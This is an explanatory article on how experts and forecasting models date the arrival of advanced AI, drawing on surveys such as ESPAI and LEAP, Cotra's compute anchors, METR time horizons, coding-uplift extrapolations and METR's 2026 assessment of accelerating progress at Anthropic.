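AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers the complaint about slanted questions by noting that everyone who finished the survey had to consider outcomes like extinction in two different ways. In 2023, the median chance given to such outcomes was 5% on three differently worded questions and 10% on a fourth. This is decent evidence that no single wording produced the result. It doesn't address Dietterich's case, because people who object to the whole subject leave the survey before they reach any of these questions.

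### Forecasting what the panel will say

LEAP reduces the refusal problem by keeping the same panel for three years, but its question about the pace of AI progress is hard to score, because no official statistic will record whether progress up to 2030 was "slow" or "rapid". The Forecasting Research Institute therefore asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would eventually choose each description. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario, and the institute at first reported this figure as the scenario's probability.

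The probability that progress will be rapid is easy to confuse with the share of panelists expected to call it rapid. Suppose one expert sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist will call it rapid, and otherwise expects none of them to. Another is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of panelists to call it rapid anyway. Asked for the expected share, both would answer 23%, though the second gives the rapid scenario no chance.

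A reader raised the problem in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the blogger titotal later published a full analysis. The institute revised its report and the post. The answers did not change, and they are still usable as guesses about the panel.

For AGI, wave 8 used a better form of the question. More than half of the panel either will or won't agree before 2100 that AGI exists, so a percentage here is a real probability, though of agreement rather than of AGI's arrival. The panel could agree too late if panelists are slow to concede that a system meets the definition, or too early if they are too easily impressed by a striking product. The definition is also open to some argument, because the Forecasting Research Institute's main text sets the standard at the 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote to the same article describes the milestone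 as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work.

The experts' answers varied widely, as in every survey. If the panel does agree, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it will do so by 2039, with a median year of 2050. The same people dated a nearer milestone, AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The twenty years between the experts' two median dates roughly indicate how much work they think will remain after AI can handle a full day's programming.

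### Inside and outside the companies

Surveys of published authors combine people who build the largest systems with people who read about them. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 to find out whether these groups think differently (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had recently done so. Nine were at universities, and the others worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

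Company and university researchers agreed about the early stages. Seventeen of the 25 described a similar sequence, in which AI gets better at programming, then takes over parts of research under human direction, and finally runs whole research projects alone. One company scientist thought that a model really good at coding would already be "almost" very good at AI research. Company researchers were more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion to follow, in which AI designs better AI at an ever faster rate without needing people, while university researchers were more sceptical.

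This disagreement affects the dates people give. Someone who expects AI research to speed itself up will expect HLMI soon after programming is automated, while someone who doesn't may accept the same date for programming but still expect HLMI decades later.

Company researchers have access to unreleased models, but they also have a stake in the answer, so their access doesn't settle the question. Outsiders may soon see even less of the newest systems. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of speeding up AI research, half expected companies to keep those models internal, and only a fifth expected a public release.

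The study can show that the divide exists but not how large it is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and their response rate was about the same as ESPAI's. They found many of the interviewees through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and others through recommendations. Five of the nine university participants were doctoral students, so "leading researchers" is a loose description. The study has a good sample of people who have thought about the question, but its percentages can't be generalized to the whole field.

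### Thirteen years in fourteen months

Between 2016 and 2022, the ESPAI date for HLMI hardly moved, so the expected wait shortened as the years passed. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) put the wait at 37 years, down from 45 in 2016. (The 2022 survey's date was first reported as 2059 and became 2060 after corrections to the data.) If respondents had kept assuming the same constant yearly chance of arrival, the wait would have stayed at 45 years and the date would have moved to 2067, so the steady date reflected a change of view. Then, in the fourteen months before October 2023, the date moved thirteen years earlier and the wait shrank to 24 years.

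The obvious cause is the release of new chatbots between the two surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, and other companies followed with chatbots of their own. Researchers who had thought of fluent conversation as a distant goal could now try it themselves. AI Impacts also expanded its sample from two publication venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found that the extra venues made no notable difference. The balance between the two question forms does not explain the change either, because even the form that produced later dates gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, shorter than the combined figure of 37 years in 2022.

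Surprisingly, the other forecasts moved little. For 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date became only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it became later. The year by which HLMI was given a 10% chance of arriving moved from 2029 to 2027. If researchers had concluded that the whole field was advancing much faster, these nearer dates should have moved more.

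The date moved so far partly because of the shape of the pooled curve. By Adamczewski's figures for 2023, the curve climbs from 20% to 50% in 16 years, then takes 63 years to reach 80%. Where the curve is flat, a small change in probability moves the date by many years. In 2022 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between the 2023 figures for 2047 and 2110 puts the chance by 2060 at 56%, and the real figure is probably a little higher because the curve bends. So a rise of perhaps six to ten percentage points in the average answer was enough to move the 50% date thirteen years, from 2060 to 2047. The FAOL curve is flatter still, which helps explain why its date fell by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116, in the same period.

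This makes the change less dramatic, but a rise of six to ten points among thousands of researchers in little over a year is still large. Grace and colleagues found that the fall in the FAOL date was unlikely to be a sampling accident (*p* = 0.0052, among respondents who were given fixed probabilities). ESPAI reports each round as a whole and doesn't follow individuals between rounds, so it can't show whether any researcher revised their date. Saying that "the field now expects AI thirteen years sooner" suggests that a typical researcher did.

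LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show how individual answers change. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity ranks as an 8 and the rise of humans as a 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than that and 11% went down by more than that, so the averages rose even though some people moved the other way. These forecasts are about impact, not dates, but ESPAI's thirteen-year shift may well hide a similar mix of individual changes.

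Nobody in any of these surveys had seen the evidence of late 2026. LEAP's eighth wave, for example, closed on 11 May, six months before Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for SAR into 2027. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most capable AI, but this is a view about policy and doesn't supply a date.

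## How is a date computed from trends in computing power and AI performance?

A model that computes a date expresses each assumption as a number, so when new evidence appears, anyone can change the relevant number and see how far the date moves. This isn't possible with a survey response such as "2047", which doesn't show the assumptions behind it. Since 2020, many of the best-known computed dates have come from three kinds of model, which measure the remaining work in arithmetic operations, in hours of human labour, or by how much AI speeds up programmers.

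### The cost of training a mind

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020 when human-level AI would arrive. Her draft report estimated the date of transformative AI from the computing power needed to train it. Moravec and Kurzweil had earlier used the computing power needed to run a mind, which is much less.

Nobody knew how much computation was needed, so she spread her probability over several biological quantities. The lowest is the computation a brain does while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ operations (10¹⁵ a second for 10⁹ seconds, or about thirty years). The highest, about 10⁴¹, is a rough estimate of all the computation nervous systems did during evolution. She gave 65% of the weight to neural networks that do about as much computation per second as a brain and are trained with 2020 methods.

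Suppose such a network does 10¹⁶ operations for each second of experience and needs 6 × 10¹⁴ examples, which is roughly what Cotra's extrapolation from smaller networks implies. If each example has to last nine hours before the network gets useful feedback, training takes about 2 × 10³⁵ operations. If thirty seconds is enough, training takes about a thousandth as many. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, Cotra gave the biological quantities a combined weight of 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that they were all much too low.

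The rest of the model estimates how much training someone could afford in each year:

affordable compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar × gain from better algorithms

A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020. Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the compute needed about as often. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it levelled off at about 1% of American GDP, which would be roughly $500 billion in 2050. Thirty years contain twelve halvings, so hardware and algorithms each contribute a factor of 4,096. The product for 2050 is about 8 × 10³⁵ operations, measured by what they would achieve with 2020 algorithms. Roughly half of Cotra's distribution lies below that amount, which puts her median near 2050. (This simplified version ignores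 the limits she set on long-run progress in hardware and algorithms.)

The same arithmetic gives about 1.2 × 10³³ operations for 2040, 700 times less than for 2050. So anyone who thinks training needs 700 times less compute than Cotra estimated gets a date ten years earlier. Reducing the experience per example from nine hours to thirty seconds is a larger change, a factor of 1,080.

In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that networks could learn much of what they needed from short examples. She had also seen faster progress than she expected. And she now required less of the AI she was forecasting, because one that could automate AI research might soon bring about the remaining capabilities.

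Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought that estimating AI's arrival from the brain's computation could not work, however carefully it was done. In 2021 he pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AI to arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and machines use energy so differently that the power one needs is no guide to what the other needs, and he thought the same was true of computation. The amount of computation needed depends on the training method, and nobody knew which method would work. Moravec had already used such an estimate in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010.

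Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that the model was more useful for bounding the date than for pinpointing it. If someone could probably build transformative AI by training a brain-sized network with known methods, a better method would only bring the date forward. On this reading, Yudkowsky's objection is a reason to expect transformative AI before 2050, and a reason to expect it later only if known methods would fail at any affordable size.

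Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that most of the disputed assumptions in Cotra's report held up better than her critics' alternatives, but that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. The growth rates she assumed now look like a serious weakness. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa assumes that better algorithms make each operation five times as productive every year and that computing power grows 2.6-fold. Together, these give 13-fold growth a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the early years of Cotra's forecast. At Kwa's rates, the progress she expected in ten years would take about three and a half. Kwa calls his figures educated guesses, but even much lower ones would make her date many years earlier.

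### Measuring AI in hours of human work

Cotra had to guess how capable a network of a given size would be. By 2025 forecasters could extrapolate measured performance instead. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR proposed the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR gets that number. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, METR counts it as a four-hour task. Each AI then attempts each task several times, and every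 attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

METR fits a curve to the results. In an analysis of its own method, METR (2026) gives a formula for the probability *p* that an AI completes a task of length *t*, which simplifies to

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

*h* is the 50% time horizon, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. With *h* at 12 hours and β at 0.6, which is roughly right for Claude Opus 4.6, the AI has an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour one. Its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes.

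A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. The AI is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes.

The figures for the first four models below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the range for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
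| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR calculates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, using only models that set a new record. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 91-fold in 986 days, or 6.5 doublings at 151 days each. METR's line for the period since 2023 gives 131 days instead, because it takes account of the models in between and doesn't have to pass through the first and last points. The fitted doubling time is 196 days for the whole period since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025)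 put it at about 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically.

Someone who thinks a milestone requires a certain horizon can now work out a date:

years left = doubling time in years × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

Suppose the present horizon is 8 hours and the milestone requires 167 hours, which is about a month of full-time work. The horizon must then grow by a factor of 20.9, or 4.4 doublings. That takes 2.5 years if each doubling takes 210 days, and 1.6 years if each takes 135 days.

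By May 2026 the leading models were too capable for the test to measure well, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported METR's results from a new set of tasks, some much longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from a 40-hour week to 167 hours in a little over seven months.

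### Which errors in the horizon matter

The horizon of any single model is very uncertain. *Time Horizon 1.1* used 228 tasks, but only 31 were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. When METR left out its published tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a handful of machine-learning tasks that this model did unusually well.

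The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter horizon when its record improves. When METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had forced the curve to slope gently, which kept it high for long tasks. Without those failures, the curve could drop more steeply.

But such errors barely change the dates if they affect every model by a similar factor, because they move the whole line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which would shift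 the dates by about five months at 131 days per doubling. An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it could change the slope. This could happen if METR used more skilled people for its harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

The required horizon is far less certain than the present one. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether full automation of coding needed an 80% horizon of one month or a hundred years. Those answers are about ten doublings apart, which would take 3.7 years if the horizon doubles every 131 days and almost six years if it doubles every 210.

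Cotra gives a reason to expect the lower figure. A team can divide a year-long software project into many shorter tasks more easily than it can split an hour of debugging among several people. If AI managers could divide projects well enough, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to handle a project of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project that well might itself take two months.

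Predicting future growth is another weak point. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It argues that companies had been rapidly increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, from a small base. Once reinforcement learning took up a large share of total compute, it could grow only as fast as the total, so progress should slow in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

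The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most jobs, because they are self-contained and a program can usually check the answer. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged its work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. The people METR times are also new to the material, so a task it rates at eight hours may take much less time for an employee who knows the project. *How to game the METR plot* adds that companies train their models on the kinds of task METR uses, which makes progress on the test a poor guide to progress elsewhere.

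How much this objection matters depends on whether AI is improving at ordinary work as fast as it is on the measured tasks. If AI's horizon on ordinary work is a tenth of its measured horizon and grows at the same rate, ordinary work is 3.3 doublings behind, or about fourteen months at 131 days per doubling. METR found some support for this assumption about growth, since horizons in other fields grew at similar rates from different starting points. But if some abilities are hardly improving, no correction factor will give the right date. The November tests included work that calls for judgment, such as designing new evaluations of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. One round of tests can't establish a rate of improvement, but it does show that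 AI can have a week-long horizon on checkable tasks and still fail at an important part of AI research.

### From horizons to the Automated Coder

A straight line also leaves out the causes of horizon growth, which could slow if companies run short of chips or money, or quicken if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Tom Davidson had already added that feedback to Cotra's approach in his Full Takeoff Model. He divided AI research and development into many tasks and worked out how much faster it would go as machines took them over. His settings dated AGI to 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, the same model with newer data on compute and algorithms gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

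The AI Futures Model, whose November 2026 forecast for SAR opened this account, combines such feedback with measurements of what AI can do. It moves forward in small steps of time:

1. It takes projections of the leading company's computing power and research staff.
2. It combines human labour, AI labour and the computing power available for experiments into a rate of research, and converts this into more efficient software, with each further gain harder to achieve.
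3. It multiplies software efficiency by training compute to get effective compute, which is how much training compute would have been needed without the better software.
4. It uses effective compute to work out how much coding AI can do, and adds that labour to the next round of research.

In the AI Futures Project's model, the Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches a required level. The project runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs to produce a probability distribution over dates. Research taste is the important input for progress from the Automated Coder to SAR and beyond.

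In December 2025, the forecasters used METR's horizons to set the required level. They had to choose a required horizon and a doubling time, and decide whether each doubling would take less time than the last. The AI Futures Project prefers to assume that it would, because it expects AI to eventually beat people at tasks of any length, so the horizon should become infinite at some finite date, which cannot happen with a constant doubling time. When Kokotajlo assumed a constant doubling time instead, his date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034.

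The next update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), changed the other two choices. It used data to shorten the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut his required 80% horizon from three years to one, a judgment he made because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. With these changes, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

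### Using speed-ups and revenue instead

By August 2026 the forecasters wanted a measure with a clearer finishing line. They chose coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so Lifland and colleagues extrapolate the uplift minus 1, which they expect to grow exponentially for some time:

months left = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

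Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the required uplift is 32, the full model's estimate, the date is less than four months later. An error in the threshold therefore changes the date much less than it did with horizons.

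The present uplift matters more, and estimates of it vary widely. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In April, Anthropic's staff reported an average of about 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, raising the uplift from 1.2 to 4 moves the date from May 2029 to September 2027.

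The doubling time came largely from the same kind of survey. Anthropic's figures rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newer model was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months after considering the views of colleagues who thought progress was slower. Part of the rise from 1.25 to 4 may come from comparing different people and different averages, because the 1.25 is a median for some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the 4 is a geometric mean.

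METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a better way to get such numbers. In a pilot, METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the other group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered only one task and compared two AI models rather than AI with no AI. But repeating it with each new model could show how fast uplift is growing without relying on people's impressions of their own productivity.

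The third measure is the revenue of the leading AI company. It has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters extend this relationship to the revenue they expect of a company that has just built an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices, competition and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

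Kokotajlo was struck that all three measures gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three measures and the measures share the rest of the model. The forecasters acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his own uplift inputs.

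Despite this agreement, the final forecasts differ widely. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. They gave a 90% chance of it arriving by April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070, respectively. Each adjusted the model's output for things it might have missed. Lifland, for example, allowed for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

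One reader of the August update raised a deeper problem with uplift. Suppose AI does 95% of the coding almost instantly and people do the rest. The programmers finish twenty times as fast, so the uplift is 20. But if the company dismisses them, nobody does the last 5%, and the project may never be finished. A high uplift doesn't by itself satisfy the definition of an Automated Coder, which has to work without people. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. That may well happen, but data from teams that still include people can't show when.

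### Why feedback makes the date so sensitive

METR's simpler model, which has eight inputs instead of the AI Futures Model's 33, makes the feedback easy to see. If AI can do a fraction *f* of the tasks in AI research, people can concentrate on the rest, and research proceeds at the rate

*R* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ

where *L* is human labour and *C* is computing power. The exponents α and ζ are usually below 1, because doubling the staff or the computers doesn't double the results. With half the tasks automated, the staff can do as much as twice as many people. If α is 0.25, near the middle of METR's range, research goes only 19% faster. At 99% automation the staff are worth a hundred times their number, and research goes about three times as fast.

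So the feedback is weak at first and strong later, which makes it hard to measure in time to be useful. It also competes with another tendency, because better software gets harder to find as the easy improvements run out. If automation wins, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. If difficulty wins, each takes longer. Suppose the next doubling takes four months:

| | Each doubling 10% shorter | All doublings equal | Each doubling 10% longer |
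|---|---|---|---|
| 3 doublings | 10.8 months | 12 months | 13.2 months |
| 10 doublings | 2.2 years | 3.3 years | 5.3 years |
| 20 doublings | 2.9 years | 6.7 years | 19 years |

After a year of observation, the three paths differ by about ten weeks, and the horizons used to tell them apart may be wrong by a factor of two. By the twentieth doubling, the paths differ by sixteen years. METR's Kwa found similar sensitivity in the AI Futures Model, where the input that determines whether horizon doublings get easier could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That input describes the horizon scale itself and acts separately from automation, but it has the same effect on the arithmetic. Kwa therefore left horizons out of his own model, which gave a median date of late 2032 for 99% automation of AI research.

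Moving the other models' dates by a decade takes much larger changes. Cotra's date moves ten years if the required compute changes 700-fold. In a simple horizon forecast with a constant doubling time of 131 days, a ten-year delay is 28 doublings, so the required horizon would have to be about 250 million times longer. Only a change in the growth rate can plausibly move such a forecast that far. Kwa's model is most sensitive to how quickly software gets harder to improve and to how much effective compute it takes to automate the remaining tasks. Across his range for that compute, going from 50% to 99% automation takes between 2.7 and 7.5 years at the growth rates he assumed for early 2026, without feedback.

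Because of feedback, an error in the estimate of today's uplift also affects the forecast in more than one way. If uplift is higher than a forecaster thinks, AI is closer to the Automated Coder and is already speeding up the research that leads there. But AI must then have contributed some of the recent progress, so people alone were making slower progress than the trend suggests. A forecaster who adds the speed-up to the whole trend counts it twice. The AI Futures Project found a mistake of this kind in its own model, where it had treated the present rate of progress as if people had achieved it alone, and corrected it in August.

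An earlier correction of two errors in the project's April 2025 model was enough by itself to move the date for a similar milestone, the superhuman coder, about two years later. The model had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would keep improving twice as fast forever, with no allowance for improvements becoming harder to find. It had also overestimated how much AI would help before it could fully automate coding, partly because of a bug.

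## What made experts revise their dates, and why so sharply in late 2026?

Most revisions have followed something AI did or failed to do on time, though correcting an error can also move a forecasting model's date by two years. In 2023 experts were surprised by how well chatbots could talk, and by late 2026 they were surprised by how fast an AI company seemed to be improving its own models.

### Two pioneers in 2023

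Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton had thought machines more intelligent than people were thirty to fifty years away, or even further. In the spring of 2023 he left Google and shortened his estimate to between five and twenty years, though without much confidence.

Hinton revised his date because he suspected that backpropagation was a better learning method than the brain's own. His evidence was that the largest language models stored far more facts than any person knows, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain. Copies of a network can also be trained on different material and then combine the changes to their weights, while people can only pass on what they know slowly, in words. If he was right, AI researchers had less work left, because they didn't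 need to discover how the brain learns.

Bengio told the United States Senate in July 2023 that researchers like him had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could be a few years or decades away. LeCun had seen the same chatbots and still thought language models lacked an essential ingredient. How far experts moved their dates after seeing the chatbots depended on whether they had considered fluent language one of the hard parts of building human-level AI.

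### Later dates in 2025, earlier ones in spring 2026

In August 2025, Greenblatt concluded that AGI before 2029 was substantially less likely than he had believed, because AI had not advanced as fast as he had thought it might. AI companies had greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning and trained several models much larger than GPT-4. He had seen reasonably good arguments that this would bring very fast progress, perhaps a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then. Horizons did double faster than in 2024, but he thought a single jump with the release of o3 might explain the difference.

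Not everyone moved their dates later. Redwood Research, the AI safety group where Greenblatt works, noted that Anthropic was apparently the only AI company with an official date. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September that this was still roughly the company's view.

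Kokotajlo's dates are easy to misread because the milestone changes along with the year:

| When he gave it | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| When his group started writing *AI 2027* | AGI | 2027 |
| Around its publication in April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
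| August 2026 | SAR | about the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 |

Between April and December 2025, Kokotajlo's date seems to have moved later by only a year or two. But the Automated Coder is a much narrower milestone than AGI, so his date for AGI must have moved further. The AI Futures Project reported that its new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one, largely because the new model included less help from AI before that point. Kokotajlo's own view had moved less than the difference between the two models. His forecast then moved earlier. By November 2026, he expected AI to be able to replace a company's whole research staff at about the time he had given in August for replacing only the programmers.

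Experts moved their dates earlier in spring 2026 partly because new models such as Opus 4.6 had long time horizons, and partly because AI companies' revenue was growing faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

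This apparent acceleration could occur without any company growing faster than before. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, only because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total. Todd recognized this, and thought the crucial question was whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold once it accounted for most of the revenue.

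### What METR found at Anthropic

By August 2026 Anthropic was saying publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with a private version of Anthropic's risk report, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

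METR's own assessment followed on 5 November, after eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, outsiders can check only part of METR's argument.

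METR estimated that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With every developer's models included, the estimate was 1.4.

METR offered two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their recorded scores, which would make the 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which could make the 1.4 misleading. METR also considered the redacted evidence and judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if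 the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

The evaluators confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, although other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make it roughly 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation using the figure of 1.4 for all developers gives only 1.3.

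*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", and METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks, so readers cannot check much of this. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that one METR team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

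### A jump or a faster pace?

The scores might also show one big jump instead of a lasting increase in speed. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it fit well with a jump when Anthropic built its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models' scores alone could fit a jump with no lasting change in speed, but he thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its successors.)

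The forecast date depends on whether the faster progress continues. Suppose that in October 2025 someone expected the milestone in October 2029, after four more years of work at the old pace. METR's main estimate implies that the next twelve months produced roughly two years' worth of progress, leaving two years of work at that pace. If the extra progress came from a jump that won't be repeated, the milestone arrives in October 2028. If the doubled pace continues, it arrives in October 2027, or earlier if the pace keeps rising.

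### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra, whose biological anchors once gave a median date near 2050, now works at METR, but she had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she started from a doubling of overall progress and worked out how much AI must be helping each researcher.

Overall progress comes from more training compute and better software. Suppose 60 units of progress come from software and 40 from compute in a normal year. If total progress doubles to 200 while compute still supplies 40, software has to supply 160, or about 2.7 times as much. Cotra put this factor at two to three.

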